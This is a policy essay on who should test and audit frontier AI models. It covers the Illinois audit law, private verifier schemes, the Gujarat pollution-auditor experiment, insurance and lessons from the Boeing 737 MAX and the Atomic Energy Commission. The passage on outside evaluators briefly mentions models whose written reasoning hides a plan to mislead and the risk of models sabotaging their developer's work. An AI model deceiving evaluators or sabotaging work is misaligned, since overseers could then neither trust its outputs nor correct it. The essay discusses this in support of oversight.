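Even a fast committee would struggle to settle how much risk is acceptable. The AITE public safety test, for example, combines missed emergencies and false alarms into one score, so somebody has to decide how much each counts. Suppose one model misses 10% of emergencies and raises false alarms in 1% of ordinary scenes, while another misses only 2% but raises false alarms in 10%. With equal weights, the first model scores slightly better, at 0.055 to the second's 0.060 (lower is better). If a miss counts nine times as much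 as a false alarm, the second scores much better, at 0.028 to the first's 0.091. Statistics can't determine the right weights, because they depend on how many wasted trips a fire service should make to avoid missing one fire.

Legislatures or regulators should make that choice and ask the committee how to measure the result. Standards bodies can then reasonably lead on methods. They would be poor main testers because most of them have no evaluators or models. If they were the main decider, they would be making political decisions in meetings that the public cannot follow.

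### Institutes as suppliers of evidence

Institutes could do the research that standards bodies base their methods on. For example, an institute could work out how many failed attempts at a hacking task are enough to suggest that a model cannot do it. Other institutes would repeat the experiment, and a standards body would then specify a minimum number of attempts and a way to report the uncertainty. Accreditors could check that private laboratories followed the method, and a law could refer to it, so the institute's research would influence many tests that it did not run itself.

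There is some evidence that the early stages of this have happened. In December 2025 the US centre hosted members of the institutes' network in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations. NIST (2026) reported two months later that the preliminary consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including its draft guide to running benchmarks. The network's joint guidance followed in July. NIST was describing its own influence and may have overstated it, but the order of events fits its account.

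The draft guide covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST acknowledges "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Red-teaming and uplift studies depend more on the skill of the people doing them and will be harder to standardise. The network's guidance is also only advice, so no accreditor has to check laboratories against it, and following it creates no legal presumption.

In Europe, the institutes' work still has no route into standards, because the committees are writing standards for high-risk products while the institutes mostly study frontier models. The Commission could create a route by requesting standards for general-purpose models. If it did so this month and the committees worked at the same pace as before, the first standard would be ready in spring 2030.

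## Independent auditors: Illinois law and licensed private verifiers

Most standards bodies leave others to check whether companies follow their standards, and in many industries private auditors do this. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require such audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York already make large developers publish their safety practices and report incidents, but neither requires an audit.

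Private firms could employ many more assessors than one institute could, and ministers could not rename or redirect those firms. But under the Illinois law and most similar proposals, AI companies would choose and pay their own auditors.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois Senate passed the bill, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer must hire an auditor every year if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first meets both conditions, whichever is later.

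The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks. A framework is the company's written plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could, in one incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The plan has to explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if so, and how it protects the model from theft. It also has to cover risks from models the company uses internally, which testing before release can easily miss.

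The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have shown competence, including by having employed or contracted with experts in frontier safety. Illinois does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

Auditors have a right to all the material they reasonably need, including the unredacted versions of public documents. The company can require them to read this material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes or copies may struggle to defend a critical finding that the company disputes.

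In the report, the auditors state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any important failures, assess its internal controls and disclose their own conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask to see the report, but the company may redact their copy too. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to sometimes receive the full text.

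An unfavorable audit report does not stop a release. The attorney general can sue a company that skips its audit or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, far less than the EU's maximum fine.

### Marking a company against its own promises

The weakness of this design is that each developer writes much of the standard it must meet. For example, one company might promise to hold back any model that gives a novice measurable help with a biological weapon, then release a model a week before finishing the last of its checks. A rival might promise only to consider extra safeguards if a model can guide a novice through every step, and then consider them. An honest auditor would report a serious failure at the first company and none at the second, even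 though the second company's model might be far more dangerous. This would probably encourage the first company to make a vaguer promise the next year.

The law requires a framework to cover ten topics, including how the company uses national and international standards, and it bars the company from misleading anyone about catastrophic risk. But it sets no minimum safeguards and no level of danger at which a company must act, so a weak framework can comply if the company describes it accurately and follows it.

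The auditor also does not have to test a model. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, wants an "independent crash test" of the products instead of a check on whether a developer kept its word, according to an article by one of its staff in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go partway toward that by having verifiers judge whether a framework is adequate, according to the text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

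Even so, an audit like Illinois's can find things that a test of the model cannot. An auditor with the company's records might learn that employees had skipped a security check or that managers had overruled the safety team. The UK institute's tests can show that a model helps with hacking, but they would not reveal either of those failures.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, have been developing a more ambitious scheme since 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that governments cannot turn their goals into technical rules quickly enough to keep up with AI, and that industry has the technical skill but no authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. It proposes that the government set the outcome and let private regulators work out how to achieve it.

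A private regulator would get a licence by showing that its methods produce the outcome the government wants. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator, but they could choose which one and switch later. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on safety, because every licence holder has to meet the government's standard. If one fell short, the government could suspend, restrict or withdraw its licence.

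Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts then examines the applicants and licenses those whose work justifies "high confidence" that attackers outside government cannot use a model to get better at making certain toxins. The group decides what counts as high confidence, reviews the licence holders often, and replaces the general principle with more specific measures as it learns.

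Licensing a private verifier of AI safety is much harder than licensing a private regulator of self-driving cars, where officials can count the crashes. Nobody can count the biological attacks that a good red team prevented, and officials would need to identify a bad red team before an attack happened. The government's experts would need their own tests, and some would need clearance to see classified weapons research. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit more technical staff. An AI safety institute already has such people, and it could check a verifier by trying to break a model that the verifier had passed.

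Several countries could also license the same verifier, each setting its own outcomes, so a developer might satisfy all of them with one contract. A country like South Korea, whose institute has six evaluators, could then benefit from work paid for in larger markets.

Connecticut has gone furthest of the American states interested in private verification, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay by the law professor Gabriel Weil. This spring the state passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia is studying the idea. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits failed this year.

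These state schemes owe more to Dean Ball, who also defended the US centre, than to Hadfield and Clark. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written while he was a fellow at Fathom, proposed voluntary certification for developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. A voluntary scheme is easier to pass into law, but a developer that expects to fail can stay out. A mistaken certificate could also leave people injured by the model unable to sue the company that made it.

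### Developers choosing their own referees

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. If one verifier wants three more weeks of testing and another is satisfied now, a company in a hurry has a reason to prefer the second. Even without bribery, the strict verifier loses customers until it relaxes its standards or closes.

In defence of licensing, Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be three separate organisations. That is true, but it does not help much if the builder picks the tester. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that also supports licensing, expects a market for verifiers to attract top people, including former engineers from the big AI companies. It probably would, though an engineer who has just left a developer may be reluctant to embarrass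 old colleagues or may hope to go back.

The best answer comes from Hadfield and Clark, who would have the government watch the verifiers. They argue that supervising five or ten private regulators is easier than supervising a thousand AI companies, and that competitors would report one another for cheating. To show what happens when governments neglect this job, they cite credit-rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing, whose oversight by the US aviation regulator was badly underfunded before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

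The argument that governments can oversee a few verifiers more easily than many developers is weak for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies build the leading models and overseeing five verifiers is no easier than overseeing five developers. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that two or three companies would be too few to support a competitive market of regulators.

### What happened in Gujarat

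The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether changing the auditors' incentives would make them report more honestly.

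They worked with the regulator on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audits. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which ran for two years and made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000, which was often less than an honest audit cost.
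- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

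About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst polluters.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also warned that the results may not apply to other industries.

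The comparison with Illinois is still uncomfortable, because Gujarat's old system had safeguards that Illinois lacks.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | Central pool | The developer |
| State approval of auditors | Every two years | Every two years | None |
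| Limit on keeping the same auditor | Three years | Assigned each year | None |
| Independent rechecks | Very little oversight | 20% of readings | None required |

Illinois forbids fees that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor can still hope that the client will hire it again next year. The best protection against this conflict of interest is publicity, because researchers and journalists will be able to read at least part of each report, and an auditor that missed something obvious could lose its reputation.

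### Few developers and few auditors

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and 34 to 42 audit firms, depending on the year. Frontier AI has only a few developers and perhaps even fewer firms that could audit them properly, so some of the reforms are easier to copy than others.

Central payment would be the easiest option. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the law, so legislators could add the audit fees to that charge and have the state pay the auditors. Developers would still fund the system, but none could threaten to take its money to another auditor. This matters more when auditors have few clients, because an auditor with two equally large clients loses half its income if either leaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) cites the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

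Random assignment was useful in Gujarat mainly because it took the choice of auditor away from the plant. The draw itself would matter less if few firms were qualified to audit AI developers. If there were three and one had a conflict of interest, the draw would only decide between the other two. A public body could still take the choice away from developers by assigning auditors according to their skills, so that a firm of cyber experts did not end up assessing biological risks.

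The rechecks would need redesigning. If five developers had one audit a year each and the state rechecked each audit with a 20% probability, it would recheck one a year on average, and none in about a third of years. The state would do better to repeat a few tests from every audit.

A recheck of an AI audit would also be harder to interpret than one in Gujarat. There, two teams measured the same pollutants at the same spot with the same equipment, so a large, consistent difference was suspicious. If an auditor fails to get past a model's safeguards and an institute later succeeds, the auditor may have been careless, dishonest or unlucky. The state could learn more by asking for records of how many attempts the auditor made and with what tools. Audits in Gujarat were often priced so low that some auditors probably skipped required readings. Records would expose the same shortcut in AI audits.

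It is also hard to design payments that reward auditors for accuracy. Bova (2024), in *Both eyes open*, used a mathematical model of auditors and AI companies to compare ways of paying auditors. In the model, rewarding auditors mainly for catching unsafe companies worked poorly. Good auditors deterred unsafe behavior, so they caught few companies and earned too little to justify investing in better tests. Paying auditors every time, unless the government found that they had missed something they should have caught, worked better. Gujarat's accuracy bonus followed similar logic, since an auditor could earn it by correctly reporting that a plant was clean.

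Bova's model began with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Reducing the auditors to ten made no difference, but reducing the companies to ten weakened the benefits of paying auditors. This is a problem for frontier AI, which few companies develop. The model also requires a government that can detect auditors' mistakes, and a government without skilled testers could not do that.

The threat of losing a licence would also be weaker. If only three firms were qualified, banning one would remove a third of the capacity, so officials might forgive a failure they would have punished in a larger market.

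Finally, honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the state had set limits and punished plants that broke them. Illinois has not set comparable limits for AI, so an honest auditor there could confirm that a company had followed its plan even if the plan was inadequate.

### Insurance instead of licences

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance. Unlike a verifier, which has already collected its fee, an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk. It therefore has a reason to demand good tests, charge careless developers more, and refuse to cover those that hide their problems.

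This works only if victims can sue. In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance without liability law would probably not make companies pay for the harm they cause. The idea therefore conflicts with Ball's scheme, which rewards developers with protection from some lawsuits.

Insurers may not be ready for the job. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers often cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safety controls exist, so they cannot price the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security. Since January 2026, standard forms have let American insurers exclude AI from their policies, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently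 audited, says Anthropic chief*. Exceptions include Google's arrangement with three insurers to cover some of its cloud customers, and several start-ups now specialise in AI cover.

The larger problem is that insurance is weakest against the worst disasters. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil accepted that no plausible policy could cover an accident that killed a million people. Every policy has a limit, and an insurer has little financial reason to care about damage beyond it. Under a policy with a $10 billion limit, a $1 trillion disaster would cost the insurer no more than a $10 billion one. Those extreme cases are the main reason governments set up AI safety institutes.

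Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters itself. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join the scheme, and each would pay a fee based on its risk. This would let the government reward safer behaviour without going through an insurer. But Trout admits that the financial logic fails for existential risks, because a government could not pay for those either.

Insurance still requires an assessor, because somebody has to estimate how dangerous a developer is before setting a price. A private insurer would hire evaluators or employ its own. Under Trout's scheme, the government would need the estimate, and an institute would be well placed to provide it. Insurance would still improve on the Illinois system in one respect, because the organisation hiring the evaluator would lose money if the evaluator was too lenient.

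### What outside evaluators can see

Private evaluators already test frontier models, so their experience gives some idea of how auditors would fare without a legal right to information. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Apollo Research, surveyed the field at the end of 2025. Those staff know the work well, but their organisations might benefit from more of it.

Most evaluators had only black-box access, like an ordinary customer. A few got a model early or with extra privileges. Black-box access seriously limits an organisation like Apollo, which looks for deception. A model's final answer may look honest even if its written reasoning contains a plan to mislead, and an evaluator who sees only the answer would miss the plan. A similar lack of information limited METR's test of o3 in 2025.

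Governments got some of the deeper access. Brundage and colleagues report a small but growing number of projects in which government institutes saw models' reasoning or companies' internal documents. Direct access to a model's internal workings remained very limited for everyone.

Companies sometimes let private evaluators read their safety cases. METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, and outside experts reviewed OpenAI's safety testing for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first real audits of a frontier developer. Such reviewers can find gaps in a company's reasoning but have to rely on the company for many of the facts.

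Developers also have a lot of control over what happens to the findings. The contracts are usually confidential, and the company can influence when the test takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Some companies do not name the evaluators they used. Companies may also redact what an evaluator publishes, as Anthropic did in the case the MP Liam Byrne raised with the prime minister. Tech Policy Press adds that many assessors are small, so they could become financially dependent on the companies they test.

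The Illinois law will improve some of this. Auditors will have a legal right to internal documents, and companies will have to publish the audit reports, though with redactions. But companies will still choose their own auditors, and could pick a less demanding firm over METR or Apollo.

### Standards for the auditors

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unlike financial auditors, frontier AI auditors have barely any such standards, and they have about a year to develop some before the first audits are due.

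Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors mostly study one system and depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine how the whole company manages risk. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and say the leading developers should reach the second soon.

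These levels would make audit reports easier to compare. The Illinois law requires each report to describe its methods, but two auditors could reach the same verdict after very different amounts of work, and a clean result from a shallow review is much weaker evidence than one from a deep investigation.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews. Illinois requires only one audit a year, which is a long gap given how quickly the UK institute has found AI systems to be improving at cyber tasks.

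Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, has founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote independent audits. He told Fortune that "there's no one forcing" AI companies "to work with third-party experts", The Decoder reported. AVERI has potential conflicts of interest too. Its funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could gain from wider auditing (Fortune, 2026). It has also accepted donations from current non-executive employees of frontier AI companies.

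Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to government ones mainly because they doubt that governments can hire and keep enough experts, and because they do not want one institution to have too much control over AI. The UK institute has a hundred or more technical experts, which weakens the first argument, at least for a country willing to pay for them. Events in Washington strengthened the second argument, because a White House that can tell its own testing centre to stop publishing would find it harder to silence several private firms, especially if a law required their reports to be public.

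They still want governments to supervise the auditors. They suggest a nonprofit modelled on the board that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron scandal. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Such a board could review paperwork and conflicts of interest with a modest staff, but it would need evaluators as good as the auditor's own to find out whether the auditor had missed a dangerous ability in a model. An institute could lend it those evaluators. They would also need access to the model, which the Illinois law does not give to the state.

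## How other high-risk industries divide testing between public and private bodies

Illinois will leave audits of frontier AI developers to private firms. Other industries divide this kind of work in different ways. Government inspectors check nuclear plants' defences against hackers, while private laboratories check radio equipment. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine such systems to work out who should test advanced AI. It concluded that governments should run the tests for the most serious dangers themselves, and that the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff for this.

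### Nine industries compared

Stein and colleagues started with sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure and kept those that innovate fastest, judging by patents. From each, they picked a typical product or security system. Eight of the nine cases are American: aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cyber security of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

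For each case, the researchers asked who writes the test, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They also rated the industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven conditions. Four of these make up what they call "criticality": how badly a failure could hurt outsiders, how uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The other three are how few companies dominate the market, how rare the necessary skills are, and how much the public cares. Most of these are hard to measure directly, so they used stand-ins. For instance, they judged uncertainty by the length of an industry's international standards and the share of those standards still under development.

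Public bodies did more of the testing where criticality was high and a few companies dominated. This is evidence of how governments have arranged testing, but it doesn't show that the arrangements work. Stein and colleagues assumed that a system works when the assessor suits the conditions, and they did not measure whether any of the nine systems made products safer.

They also could not settle where AI belongs. Its average rating ranged from 1.7 to 2.86, compared with 1.5 for credit ratings and 2.66 for nuclear cyber security. The comparison is therefore most useful to people who already agree that some AI risks are severe, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks they are small.

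### Testing for help with biological weapons

Stein and colleagues turn their findings into three steps for choosing who should run a test, such as one that checks whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A government first asks how critical the test is, then who has the people, skill and access to run it efficiently, and finally which assessor fits both answers.

This test is critical on all four counts. An attack could kill people who have never used the model. There are too few past cases to estimate the risk reliably. A thorough test takes specialists weeks, often with the model's safeguards switched off, and the results could help an attacker. The government should therefore use a public body or appoint outside specialists itself, rather than let the developer choose the assessor.

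A private firm could probably hire biologists faster than a government institute could, but the institute can more easily get clearance to use classified research. The institute may work more slowly, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so it should be able to keep up. If there were hundreds of developers, the government might have to give private firms some of the work anyway.

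The third step is to assign the work. The institute could write the test with help from academics and from the developer's engineers, who know the model best. Its own staff would run the test, with cleared specialists filling any gaps in their skills, and would judge the results.

By contrast, a private firm could give the model a multiple-choice biology exam cheaply, through the service ordinary customers use, without learning any secrets. Stein and colleagues would also leave most checks of a developer's management and security to private auditors, except for security audits that could expose dangerous information. A public body would accredit the private auditors and penalise poor work.

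Stein and colleagues left enforcement out of their analysis, so their three steps end with the judgement. The study therefore supports making institutes the main testers for the worst dangers, but it does not settle who should be able to block a release. They do recommend that AI regulators guarantee access to models and consider linking audit results to enforcement.

### Where "hundreds of staff" comes from

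Stein and colleagues estimated staffing in two ways. The first applies the staffing ratios of existing regulators to AI. They calculated that 1,822 people at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, do work comparable to auditing. They divided that by the industry's revenue, which they put at $63 billion, to get about 29 people per billion dollars. They put the American generative AI industry at $25 billion in 2024, so the same ratio gives about 720 people. They did this for several industries and gave the results as ranges.

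| Industry | US government staff doing this work | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cyber security | 36 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 29 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cyber security | 11 | 14 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues call this "only a first, simplistic estimate", and some of its results are odd. The medical-device regulator does much more of its own testing than the power-grid regulator, yet its ratio gives about half as many staff. The nuclear figure depends on 36 people in a tiny market, which the study's appendix values at $360 million. That value would give 2,500 staff instead.

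Revenue is also a poor guide to how much testing AI needs. If AI revenue grew to $100 billion, matching aviation's ratio of staff to revenue would require about 2,900 people, even if the same few companies released the same number of models.

For the second estimate, Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people it would take to assess one model. If the risks proved serious, four kinds of test would each need between 10 and 100 people for a month: expert attacks on the model, attempts to draw out its full abilities, studies of how people use it, and studies of its effects on society. A government that ran all four on one new model a month would need 40 to 400 people year-round.

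This method is more convincing because it starts from the work to be done, but a tenfold range from 11 people is still very rough. The UK institute's technical staff falls within that range, while the US centre's budget would put it at the bottom of the range at best.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Stein and colleagues rank aviation second of the nine industries for government involvement, but that ranking reflects how the system is supposed to work. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX airliner, Boeing employees did most of the checking on the agency's behalf.

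Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees. The FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2013, the FAA gave Boeing 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks.

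The employees who did this work still depended on Boeing for their pay and careers, a closer tie than the one that distorted factory audits in Gujarat. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". The House committee also found several cases in which they did not give the FAA important safety information because no rule required them to.

The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, concluded that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight control software until after the first crash. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined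 whether poor communication had kept anyone from seeing the consequences of that change. DW reported that the panel also found that the FAA had too few staff and too little expertise to oversee MCAS effectively. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

Investigators disagreed about how much delegation itself was to blame. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the House report, called delegation excessive and said it had eroded the FAA's oversight. The international reviewers concluded that, with adequate oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" (quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*).

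Both could be right. A regulator can delegate safely as long as its engineers understand the product well enough to know which tasks to take back. But engineers who rarely examine designs themselves have fewer chances to learn this, so heavy delegation can gradually become unsafe. The investigations give good evidence that the FAA lacked knowledge of MCAS, but weaker evidence that delegation was the cause.

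More expertise would not have solved every problem at the FAA, because its senior managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, including over a safety issue with the MAX's rudder cables.

In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gave the agency a say in which employees act on its behalf, and let it penalise managers who interfere with them. The FAA had addressed many of the weaknesses by February 2021, according to AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), and it accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

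Two of the 14 were still open in June 2026. One would update the rule for changed products, which lets reviewers skip any part of an existing design that a change doesn't affect. The international review had found that this approach can miss how several changes work together.

Company influence also continued after the crashes. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. According to a separate report for the committee, based on whistleblowers' accounts, the FAA was still investigating undue pressure on employees who did delegated work.

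### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

While the FAA relied too much on a company, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had conflicting duties, because it developed nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated reactor safety. The AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion, according to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work.

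The Atomic Energy Commission first tried to resolve the conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power by reorganizing its staff. In 1961 it moved its regulatory staff out of the general manager's office and had their director report directly to the commissioners. But the commissioners were still responsible for both promotion and regulation, so the conflict remained.

In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that broke up the AEC. Its two successors began work the following January, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025). The NRC took over regulation, and a new energy research agency, later merged into the Department of Energy, took over most of the AEC's other work. About 2,000 employees went to the NRC and more than 6,000 to the research agency.

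The split removed the formal conflict, because the agency that licensed reactors was no longer also supposed to promote them. The NRC (2014) credits the separation with leading the way to credible oversight of the industry. The NRC has an interest in saying so, but a regulator with one job is at least easier to hold to account.

The split did much less to change how people thought. The NRC began with the AEC's regulatory staff, who brought their old habits along with their expertise. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had persisted at the NRC. According to Wellock and Boyle, both new agencies also survived political attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

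Among the bodies that assess AI, the National Security Agency most resembles the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), because it wants to use the models it tests. The US centre has a milder conflict of interest, since its mission combines safety testing with promoting American innovation. The AEC's history suggests that the law should assign the promotion and use of AI to agencies other than the one that tests it, because an internal reorganisation would leave the same people in charge.

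The comparison with other industries is much less helpful in deciding whether to separate testing from enforcement. The NRC inspects nuclear plants and can also shut them down, and the FAA assesses aircraft and approves them. If anything, these two regulators are precedents for the European AI Office, which also combines testing and enforcement.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aviation regulators have an agreed measure of failure, the rate of fatal crashes, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review put at a worldwide average of one for every 2.5 to 3 million airliner flights. AI evaluators have no comparable measure. The US centre and DeepSeek, for example, disagreed about how far one of DeepSeek's models lagged behind its American rivals.

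The advantage is smaller than it seems for a new aircraft, though. A design ten times as dangerous as the average would crash about once every 250,000 to 300,000 flights, so airlines would have to fly it a great deal before the danger showed in its record. The House committee thought the excellent record of American aviation had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. For something as new as MCAS, the FAA had to predict failures from the design and tests, as AI evaluators do.

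A more important difference is that evaluators have much less time to test an AI model than an aircraft. Boeing applied for certification of the MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. Under the American system of voluntary testing, the government gets a covered AI model for up to 30 days. Suppose five developers each release six major updates a year, and testing one update for help with biological weapons takes 10 to 100 people one month. Testing all 30 would then take 25 to 250 people working all year, for that risk alone. Evaluators would have to save the full test for large changes and run a shorter one on the rest.

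Aviation regulators also learn from accidents. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and kept it grounded in the United States until engineers had fixed it. A developer can similarly withdraw a closed AI model, but not an open-weight one. An AI-assisted biological attack could also kill far more people than a plane crash, so assessors of these risks can't wait for the first disaster to learn what their tests missed.

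Having few developers is less of a difference, because a few manufacturers also dominate aviation. It makes direct government testing practical in both industries.

### What still applies

The way delegation grew on the 737 MAX is a warning for any plan to use private AI auditors, whether the product changes quickly or slowly. A government could let private firms run routine tests but require a public team to take over when a model gains a dangerous ability or a new kind of access. For example, an auditor might pass a model that only answers questions, and the developer might later let it run programs and use the internet. Like the change to MCAS, this could make the earlier assessment worthless, even though the underlying model had not changed.

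Public testers would also need to keep running difficult tests themselves. An institute that only read auditors' reports would gradually lose the ability to tell good ones from bad. Stein and colleagues recommend that institutes build expertise by doing audits, and the need for that expertise is a better reason to hire evaluators than any ratio of staff to revenue.

Auditors should have a duty to report serious dangers directly to the government. The FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, but this power was of little use when the agency did not understand the danger. Illinois has a similar gap, because auditors there give their reports to the developer, which may redact the copy that officials see.

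Aviation also has an independent investigator. After a battery fire on a Boeing 787 in 2013, the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment had been incomplete and that the FAA had failed to notice. The board does not certify aircraft, so it had no approval of its own to defend. The UK institute, by contrast, had to investigate its own July 2026 accident. An independent investigator would be useful for AI whether the main tester was an institute, a regulator or a private firm.

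## American bills that would give mandatory testing to different bodies

Congress has not yet decided who should test frontier AI. The proposals it considered in 2026 would assign testing to the US centre, licensed private firms, the Department of Energy, or a mix of government and outside testers. Anthropic, whose models any of these bodies would have to test, has circulated its own bill. The proposals also differ on who could stop a dangerous model and how much evidence they would need.

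### Putting the US centre into law

The most modest bill would give the US centre a founding statute, which it has lacked since 2023. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the centre's current budget.

Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" for the centre's duties. He offered an amendment to provide $100 million a year instead, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. He also dropped an attempt to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported more money but did not want the question to delay the bill.

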